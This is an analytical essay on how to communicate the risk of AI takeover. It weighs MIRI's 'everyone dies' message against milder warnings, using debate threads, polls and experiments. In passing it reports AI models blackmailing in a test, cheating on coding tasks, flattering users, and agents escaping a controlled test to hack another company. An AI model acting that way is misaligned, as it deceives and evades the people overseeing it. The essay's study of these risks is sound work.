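In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published its plan for persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba thought lawmakers would act strongly enough only if they understood that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children". Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, but she declined, arguing that other organizations already softened their message, that audiences discount anything that sounds like political speech, and that only the full message would motivate such drastic measures. MIRI would tell the truth as it saw it, and she wanted technical readers to hold MIRI to a high standard.

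In the comments, Greenblatt called the arguments that a takeover would kill literally everyone quite weak, and put the chance below 50% (later in the thread, at 20%). He gave the usual reasons, that an AI might be slightly kind or might gain something by trade. He also doubted that MIRI's leaders believed the claim, because Yudkowsky had mentioned that AIs might store people and sell them to aliens, and Soares had not ruled out a human future in an alien zoo. In his view, Soares's posts made unimportant points and barely touched the best counterarguments, and when critics raised those, Soares fell back on arguing about the cosmic endowment. Greenblatt suspected that MIRI had put extinction at the center of its message because it was convenient to say that everyone would die.

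Greenblatt asked MIRI either to change its message that everyone would die or to defend it. MIRI could instead say that such systems would "kill high fractions of humanity", or it could explain why AIs would keep only some brain scans when they could keep people alive and happy. Greenblatt thought it fair to describe an AI as killing everyone if it killed every human body and sold a few scans, but he objected to using those words when many people might go on living.

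Duleba answered that the more exotic outcomes would not reassure the public, and that explaining them would make MIRI seem strange for no benefit. She also found it implausible that an AI would keep people physically alive, since it could surely get whatever it wanted in some better way than farming human bodies. Another commenter pointed out that this missed Christiano's argument that an AI might care about people a little, whether or not it found them useful. The commenter also thought MIRI could not call itself a straight shooter while leaving out possibilities it didn't trust its audience to reason about.

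The commenter was right about Christiano's argument, but leaving something out is not always dishonest. Greenblatt appealed to "onion honesty", which allows a short message to simplify as long as it omits nothing that listeners would later be surprised to learn. By this test, MIRI could probably leave out the brain scans. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, thought most reasonable people would see little difference between everyone dying and a few stored humans suffering arbitrary cruelties. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Greenblatt meant a much better outcome, in which humans get a solar system or two and lead decent lives. A parent who had been warned that everyone would die would certainly be surprised to learn that the speaker thought that outcome fairly likely.

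One commenter suspected that the two sides were picturing different outcomes. The commenter thought that people at MIRI, when they granted that an AI might be a bit nice, tended to imagine brain scans on a hard drive, while others imagined a violent coup after which the survivors went on with fairly normal lives under AI surveillance.

MIRI's staff mostly replied that they meant what they said. One employee wrote that if people at MIRI thought an AI was likely to leave even a few humans biologically alive, they would not be comfortable saying that AI is going to kill everyone. In a further staff reply, the writer said such confident language would be wrong for anyone who gave even a 10% chance to a small human future on an asteroid, in a zoo or around a spare star. The writer thought the chance was far lower, and would be surprised if Soares put it as high as 10%. If MIRI came to expect that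 people would survive and only the cosmic endowment would be lost, the writer would want to change the message, even if it became less punchy.

In the same reply, the writer conceded that it was odd to argue so much over extinction when people at MIRI cared more about the cosmic endowment. But the writer was also horrified by the thought of friends and family dying, and saw no need to hide either concern. MIRI's public documents also show both concerns. In a strategy update earlier in 2024, MIRI named both human extinction and the loss of the future's potential value as results it expected. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that rushing to build superintelligence would slaughter countless people alive today who deserve life and happiness. A sincere prediction about deaths isn't dishonest just because the person making it cares even more about distant galaxies.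 But that person has less reason to check the prediction carefully, which is the more serious part of Greenblatt's complaint.

### How confident a speaker should be

One commenter defended the flat statement that everyone would die by comparing it to ordinary speech, in which someone who thinks an event is 99.99% likely can say that it will happen, provided they give their real estimate whenever the question comes up. Greenblatt agreed, and would consider the statement reasonable and honest if MIRI's leaders thought a takeover was more than 75% likely to kill literally everyone. He doubted that they were that confident, though the commenter would have been very surprised if they weren't.

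Greenblatt's 75% applies only to what follows a takeover. The title of the book also predicts the takeover, so a speaker has to multiply the two probabilities. Leaving aside other ways in which AI could kill everyone, the table shows how likely extinction would have to be after a takeover for the whole sentence to reach 75% or 90%:

| Chance of takeover if someone builds superintelligence soon | Extinction given takeover needed for 75% | Extinction given takeover needed for 90% |
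|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 90% |
| 95% | 79% | 95% |
| 90% | 83% | 100% |
| 80% | 94% | Impossible |
| 70% | Impossible | Impossible |

Levin's figures put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 78% at most, so he could use the title at the 75% standard only if he thought a takeover at least 96% likely. Greenblatt estimates that chance at about 25%, so the title would not meet the standard even if a takeover were certain.

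Even for the deaths alone, 75% seems too low a threshold for a flat prediction. A person who followed this rule might be wrong about nearly a quarter of the things they flatly predicted. That is tolerable in a remark about tomorrow's weather, because listeners don't take such remarks as certain and can look at the sky. Hardly anyone can check a prediction about superintelligence, and MIRI offers this one as a reason to close down an industry. A speaker who is 76% sure can also simply add "probably". The limit in the MIRI reply, which rules out flat language at a 10% chance of survivors, is much closer to what a listener would assume.

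Either threshold depends on who counts as dead. The MIRI employee who would not have been comfortable saying "everyone dies" if some people survived thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI would keep some human brain-states in the long term. The employee still considered the statement fair because stored people would almost certainly never live again. If an AI stored them to trade with aliens, the employee saw less than a 1% chance that this would lead to a flourishing human civilization. Someone who doesn't count stored people as dead could accept these estimates and still give "everyone dies" a probability of only about 50%.

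Some readers took Greenblatt to mean that a risk below 50% was not worth mentioning. One called this a bizarre standard and said that even 5% would be worrying. Greenblatt replied that he was worried too, and worked full time on reducing the risk, but that the argument was about whether the message was true. A 5% chance that everyone will die justifies an enormous effort to prevent it, but it doesn't justify telling people that everyone will die.

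### How Yudkowsky and Soares defend the title

Soares has stated the prediction slightly more strongly on some occasions than on others. When the podcaster Yascha Mounk asked him what the title meant, he began by repeating its "if anyone builds" almost word for word. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, shortly before the book came out, he said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". "Tend to" leaves some room for exceptions, and the sentence applies only to AIs that are indifferent to people.

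Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in the book's supplement, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* They write that the book's title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting that a friend will die when you see them raising a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life and leave them paralyzed from the neck down, but nobody would mention this while shouting. They still consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone, and they don't want unlikely exceptions to distract from that.

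The comparison explains why a short warning can leave out exceptions. It works because both friends know what poison does, so the warning only has to add that the vial contains it. With superintelligence, both of those points are in dispute. The shout is also advice, and it would be good advice even if the poison killed only one drinker in five, though it would then be a poor forecast. The book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, presents the book as explaining a forecast, so readers can fairly expect the deaths to be very likely and not only worth avoiding.

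Yudkowsky and Soares give two main reasons for expecting no survivors in *Resources for Chapter 5*. They argue that people are almost never the most efficient means to anything, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point about efficiency in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but an AI that loved symmetry could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. If it had to use humans, it would breed or clone the most symmetrical ones and store them using as few resources as possible. Farmers did something similar to chickens for eggs and meat, and some chickens now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. The same argument applies to plans for an AI that values truth or beauty. This is a good argument against expecting an AI to keep people because they are useful or interesting.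 It doesn't affect Christiano's case, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an AI that cared about people directly might treat them well.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that even an AI with many human-like preferences might not give people a small share of a good future. It could have all of humanity's values but give them little weight, in which case people might do well once its other preferences were satisfied. But it could also have a few distorted versions of those values. An AI with something like an instinct for conservation might preserve humanity after editing it to be more agreeable, much as people who love nature might remove the parasites from it.

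Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They think this hope is probably an illusion, because the AI's other preferences would distort its preference for giving people what they want, and the phrase has many meanings. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart so they couldn't kill each other, and let most of them ruin their minds. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. It might move everyone into a simulation, where the first person to master the controls would rule forever.

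This partly answers Greenblatt, who had accused MIRI of neglecting the possibility that an AI would care slightly about humans. But it supports a different conclusion from the one in the title. In several of the examples people survive, though isolated, stunted or badly governed, which gives us strong reason to doubt we would get a small utopia but only weak reason to expect extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the examples are not predictions and that they don't expect events to start down this path at all. Their case for literal extinction therefore rests mostly on the claim that an AI would not care about us. They support it by suggesting that picking up stray preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. That is a guess about minds nobody has built yet, and even if it is correct, the reasons to expect an AI to gain from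 trade remain.

Christiano's criticism of *But why would the AI kill us?* also applies here. He thought the piece did a poor job of explaining why billions of deaths were likely at all, even though he put the chance of them at about even. Someone can expect a takeover to be horribly violent and still find the published case for that incomplete.

### Critics who doubt the takeover

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, spend little time on whether an AI that took over would spare anyone. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares give no good evidence that AIs will have alien motives or a sudden opportunity to seize power.

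The supplement to the book lists six behaviors as signs of alien drives, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models in a test, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are recognizably human. They also reject the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution could shape people only through their genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, so people unsurprisingly ended up wanting things evolution never selected for. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think this is more like bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

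The other main claim that Barnett and colleagues dispute is that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after, and argue that any safety method has to carry over from the first to the second without a test. Barnett and colleagues instead expect AIs to spend a long time in the position Microsoft is in now, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world, while developers find and fix the AIs' faults.

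If this is right, a takeover is much less likely, but the argument bears only indirectly on how many people would die in one. AIs with human-like motives might want people around, as most human rulers have, but some human rulers have committed genocide. One reader objected that an AI could be dangerous without alien preferences, since a human who became superintelligent might cause disaster out of ordinary selfishness. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues also relied on the observation that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. The more recent cases of malicious AI agents that Axios cited make this less reassuring.

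Barnett had made a related case in 2024, commenting on MIRI's strategy. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while Barnett put it below 20%. He complained that MIRI's theory made no new predictions that anyone could test beforehand. One commenter replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another pointed out that they also predict the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to strike Earth can say where it will appear on the way. A third thought a fair test might be impossible, because simulated worlds simple enough to study usually contain no people to kill and no resources worth seizing. An AI that did no harm there would therefore prove very little.

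Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10–20%, with only about 1% in the following five years. In that estimate, most of the risk came from AI speeding up technology in general and making the world more dangerous, without a sudden seizure of power. Someone can therefore reject the book's story and still think there is a real chance that everyone dies.

Reviewers of the book questioned its certainty more often than they argued for a particular number of survivors. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thought the only question that mattered was whether the central claim was correct. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected in effect to treating an open question as settled, an objection compatible with taking the danger very seriously. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider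 review* describes a reader who moved toward worrying about existential risk but remained unconvinced. One counterargument was that technology companies chase profit relentlessly and would make none by killing humanity. This suggests that companies would not choose to kill people, but it has no bearing on what an AI would do after its company lost control of it.

### Other ways to say it

Several shorter warnings avoid the title's main fault, but each leaves out something important:

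| Wording | What has to be true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence could kill everyone" | Extinction is a real possibility | How likely it is, and what else might happen |
| "Most people could die" | There is a real chance that over half of humanity dies | The chance of extinction, and the survivors' loss of power |
| "Humanity could permanently lose control of its future" | AIs might take over for good | The deaths |

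"Could kill everyone" is accurate on almost every estimate in this debate, including Greenblatt's and Barnett's, but it doesn't distinguish between them. MIRI quotes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and as putting "the existential threat" above 50% on another occasion. "Could" fits both figures, and it would also fit one in a thousand. Coming from Yudkowsky and Soares, it would be misleadingly mild. MIRI's own longer statement has better wording for people with their views, calling extinction the "expected outcome" or saying that the technology is "likely" to cause it. Both phrases still make a strong claim, but they present extinction as probable rather than certain.

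"Most people could die" fits Greenblatt's view better than the title does, although it may overstate a typical case. In the 2024 thread he listed ways an AI might kill many people but not everyone, such as releasing a bioweapon to weaken its opponents, starting a world war, or slaughtering a population it considered a threat. He guessed that death tolls would center on about a billion, an eighth of humanity. For comparison, a war that killed the same share of people as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million. One commenter thought a billion was a suspiciously narrow target, and could more easily imagine a failed attempt that killed millions or a successful one that killed nearly everybody. "Billions of people could die, perhaps everyone" would cover most of these views without implying that somebody is bound to survive.

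"Permanent loss of control" describes what almost everyone who fears a takeover agrees on, because it also covers the case where everyone dies. But "permanent" is itself a confident prediction. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that human factions would fight AI factions, which would probably have human allies, and that the human factions could very plausibly win. "Control" is also ambiguous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that people obey the laws of physics in every detail without physics coercing them, and that a superintelligence could likewise run the world while leaving people's decisions their own. People would still lose any say over where civilization goes, so the phrase should specify control over humanity's future. Someone who hears only that humans might lose control could imagine either slavery or a slightly worse version of modern politics, and one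 participant in the thread expected people to reply that capitalism had already disempowered them.

Greenblatt also suggested "AIs might violently take over the world". Duleba thought this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans band together and win, but another participant found it short and accurate, and adopted it in place of "kill everyone". Unlike the wordings in the table, the phrase describes how the disaster would happen, though it would not cover a bloodless takeover.

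A speaker who has time for two sentences can avoid most of these problems by saying, "AIs could take over the world against our wishes. If they did, they might kill billions of people or everyone, and any survivors might never regain control of humanity's future." Greenblatt and Christiano could both say this truthfully. Yudkowsky and Soares could replace "might kill billions of people or everyone" with "would almost certainly kill everyone", and listeners would then know which part of the warning other worried researchers dispute.

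## How extinction warnings and milder warnings affect the public

The dispute over whether MIRI can honestly say that everyone would die doesn't settle which warning works better, because an accurate warning can fail to persuade anyone and people can respond sensibly to an exaggerated one. For years, people in this field argued about which works better mostly from intuition. Then, in September 2026, two AI researchers put the extinction warning in front of tens of millions of people within days.

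### What people expected each warning to do

Extinction warnings are easy to understand. People don't need a theory of power to grasp that their children would be killed, and it is hard to mistake such a claim for ordinary politics. But a flat prediction that everyone will die is also easy to attack. A critic only has to describe one plausible way for some people to survive, and an audience that finds this convincing may stop believing the rest of the warning too.

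"Disempowerment" is less open to that attack, but it is vague, and many people already feel they have no say in how the world is run. A warning that mentions survivors might also reassure people too much, because they may picture a small utopia, as one of Christiano's critics feared.

These predictions could all be true, because they concern different effects. An extinction warning might attract more attention than a milder one but be trusted less, or it might work on voters but not on specialists.

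In the 2024 discussion of MIRI's message, people who wanted a substitute for "kills everyone" had trouble finding one. One commenter considered "AIs kill high fractions of humanity", which they found clunky, and "overthrow the US government", which might suit national security officials but leaves out most of the danger. Another participant leaned toward "causes a national security emergency", arguing that American policymakers see little difference between that and everyone dying, and care much less than AI safety researchers do about whether 99% or 100% of people die. But officials who heard that phrase might think of China or a conventional war, so the speaker would still have to explain how an AI could take over. "Kills literally everyone" needs a similar explanation because it describes only the result.

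"Could lose control" has a different problem, which is that voters may not mean the same thing by it as the person warning them. In a later online discussion, someone who talks to voters about AI was surprised to be able to use the phrase at all. A skeptic replied that most hostility to AI is about how companies, governments and employers use it. The skeptic thought ordinary people took "loss of control" to mean their own lack of control over those institutions.

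### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, soon publicly supported him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

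Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views. Hubinger's post had 37 million two days later, when the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Christiano joined OpenAI's board that same week. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happened.

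Coxon and Hubinger said AI *could* kill everyone, a much weaker claim than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so September was a poor test of how the public responds to the stronger claim. Many listeners were shocked anyway. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Axios explained that researchers may use a 10% p(doom) to express great uncertainty about a new technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

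The coverage also grouped different outcomes together. To show that Hubinger's view was not new, Axios listed Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction alongside an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could easily include futures in which most people survive.

Hubinger does not seem to have said since then how likely he thinks a takeover is, or how often one would leave survivors. Under Greenblatt's estimates, a 10% chance of extinction would imply a 40% chance of takeover, but if every takeover killed everyone, it would imply only 10%. Of the three, only Christiano distinguished losing control from the deaths that might follow, and he gave no probability for either.

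### Who objected, and to what

Marcus objected specifically to warnings of extinction. He accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, and he liked Coxon's thread for revealing what people inside the companies believe. He does not think machines are trying to take over, at least for now, and he had never seen anyone explain carefully how superintelligent machines that did try would wipe out all of humanity.

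He also thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill us all. Investment did rise along with the warnings, but it might have risen without them. If the idea of a very powerful technology attracts investors, a warning that AI could rule the world would probably attract them too.

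The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also rejected the extinction warning but took other dangers seriously. His main fear is that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AIs to help them fight back. The first argument is a hopeful version of the case that AI would spare humanity. It does not rule out permanent disempowerment, since an AI could value humanity's existence and still govern it. A milder warning would therefore fully answer the first argument, but the second is an argument against takeover, so it applies to both warnings.

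In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect that October, the science writer Philip Ball rejected the whole concern. He called the danger a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else, and said people should respond to the framing rather than the probabilities. In his account, the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and the public has learned to react with alarm. Changing "everyone could die" to "humanity could lose control" would not satisfy him, and he might see it as the same story in more respectable language.

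Politicians were divided. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime to prevent "grave harm". "Extraordinary dangers" and "grave harm" are both milder than extinction and would cover a takeover with survivors. President Trump dismissed the warnings, and Franzen reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War also dismissed fears that AI was escaping human control.

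The companies did not disown what Coxon and Hubinger had said. Marcus says that OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar. Days later Amodei published an essay asking companies and governments to cooperate in pacing AI development and to admit more outside observers. He warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. This prediction is frightening and specific, but it doesn't mention anyone dying. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for slower development.

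Some people suspected the extinction warning was a sales pitch, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico on September 13–15. About half thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. So the warning hadn't destroyed its speakers' credibility within a week, even though prominent critics had attacked it. But people can believe a speaker is sincere without trusting them, and in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of the month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

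### Polls before and after

Results of polls on AI and human survival vary widely with the wording, so it is hard to see what September changed. The earliest poll in the table is from YouGov, which surveyed 20,810 adults in 2023. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on 3,008 registered voters. The 64% figure comes from about 2,300 responses to Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democrats. Franzen, who cites the figure, notes that a think tank has accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

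| What respondents agreed with | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| Very or somewhat likely that advanced AI will eventually threaten humanity's survival | September 2026 | 64% | Franzen |
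| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% | Anadolu Agency |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Question wording explains the differences in the table more simply than a real change in fear of extinction, which would have had to halve in early 2026 and then more than double. People agree more readily that AI "could threaten" survival than that extinction is "likely". The September figures are the highest, and their questions were also the easiest to agree with.

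Repeated questions are better evidence, and on those opinion barely moved. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, 53% did. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. The margin of error is three points for a single poll, and if the August sample was about as large, it is roughly four points for the difference between two:

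√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

A rise of three points could therefore be chance. But neither question mentions extinction, and people could become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without thinking worse of AI in their own lives.

Unease was also growing before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level of 40%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June, the same as in 2023. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Any change in opinion that autumn could be due as much to this incident as to the warnings.

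The bloggers' and politicians' arguments may also have reached only liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in the Public First poll, where 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

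Before September, believing that AI was likely to cause human extinction had done little to change people's priorities. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that high, which means that more than nine in ten of those who expected it ranked at least two other issues higher. This counts against the view that people will act once they understand that they might die. Asking voters for their top two issues again now would reveal more about September's effect than another poll on whether AI is dangerous.

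Polls show considerable support for slowing AI development. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Public First found 48% in favor of a pause and 31% in favor of continuing, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. But by then the heads of the largest AI companies were also asking for a slowdown, so this support can't be attributed to the word "extinction".

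### Experiments with different messages

The largest experiments are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they tested the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget about biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three studies between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

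The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

Reading existential headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The strongest evidence for the distraction theory comes from the second study, in which people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that extinction warnings do not systematically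 distract people from present harms.

However, they measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, and newspaper editors and regulators, unlike survey respondents, have to divide limited time between issues. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding for individuals but considers the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators an open question.

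Participants also thought existential outcomes less likely than immediate harms but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings may be due to the ten-point scale, which leaves little room to rate extinction as far worse than, say, mass unemployment. If they instead reflect what people think, a speaker would lose little by warning of a catastrophe short of extinction, because the audience gives extinction little extra weight.

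*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't connect an extinction story to their own lives. Only the first of these is specific to extinction. Someone who doubts that AI will improve quickly, or can't relate a superintelligence to their own life, would have the same trouble with a warning about disempowerment.

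Tone may matter as well as content, and the most frightening message isn't always the one that wins the most support for policy. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful appeal about existential risk from AI raised perceptions of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful appeal increased support for regulation more, partly because it made people think regulation would work. Hope of preventing a disaster is different from hope of surviving one, so the experiment doesn't show whether mentioning survivors would help or hurt.

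A real incident can make a warning more believable. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which focus group participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage they hear. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) describes a first script that relied on Musk, Altman and Amodei. It was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, and participants dismissed its future catastrophes as fearmongering. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the future problems no longer seemed implausible to them. The firm had rewritten the script between rounds, so this was not a controlled comparison. The Hugging Face story involves AIs escaping control but no deaths, so it would fit a warning about takeover at least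 as well as one about extinction.

### What an "Everyone Dies" talk did

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about the book, and he and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the event. Soares talked for 13 minutes, then Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

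| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is consistent with a bold claim impressing newcomers and making specialists skeptical, but the fall among experts comes from two people. Nobody heard a milder talk for comparison, and some of the audience may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone whom Soares convinced only of a takeover could have raised their estimate as much as someone who accepted the title in full.

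The mathematician Gowers describes his own experience as a reader in more detail. He had avoided the subject, partly because he feared that taking it seriously would bring unwanted moral responsibilities. He wondered how he could look his young grandson in the face if he believed the risk was high and did nothing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes similar avoidance. Gowers reconsidered after Jacob Tsimerman, who had left mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to join an advisory panel. Another mathematician later gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he finished within 24 hours and thought better than the reviews had led him to expect. The blunt title did not stop him from learning from the book, but he needed prompting from two colleagues before he read it.

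### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to have warned one group of extinction and another of permanent disempowerment while keeping everything else the same. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential narrative as one in which AI escapes human control with possibly catastrophic results, so they treat extinction and disempowerment as parts of the same narrative.

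The October 2025 Yahoo survey comes closest, because it asked the same people about both. In it, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. So at least a tenth must have expected a loss of control but not destruction, which suggests that the milder idea is somewhat easier to believe. But Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have called both this and a loss of control likely, perhaps because some people say that anything a pollster asks about is likely.

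It is also unclear what people mean when they say they fear losing control. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. This supports the skeptic's view that voters hear "loss of control" as a complaint about companies and governments.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives some indication of how many people the milder warning might win over. The statement, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among people who disagreed with it, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted that it posed other risks. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans had agreed with the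 statement, so at most 41% disagreed, and at most about a tenth of the population would have rejected it for that reason. A larger group of objectors thought other problems were more important, and telling them that some people would survive seems unlikely to change that.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three warnings, or nothing as a control. The warnings would say that AI might take over and kill everyone, kill most people while the rest never regain control, or leave people alive but powerless. The speaker, the cause and the stated probability should be the same in all three. Researchers would then ask how likely and how bad people thought the outcome was, whether they trusted the speaker, what they would give up to prevent it, and where AI ranked among their concerns. They should also ask people to describe the outcome in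 their own words, to learn whether they took "powerless" to mean slavery, a small utopia or life as it is now.

The differences between warnings are probably smaller than the difference between a warning and none, which was about a quarter of a point in Hoes and Gilardi's studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points, if answers have a standard deviation of 1.1, each group would need about

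2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.1² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,900 people

or 7,600 in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing whether an overstated warning loses credibility would take more. Some members of each group would also have to read a critic arguing that an AI would probably spare people, and then answer the questions again a few weeks later, when the first shock had worn off.

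## Improving how people would be treated after an AI takeover

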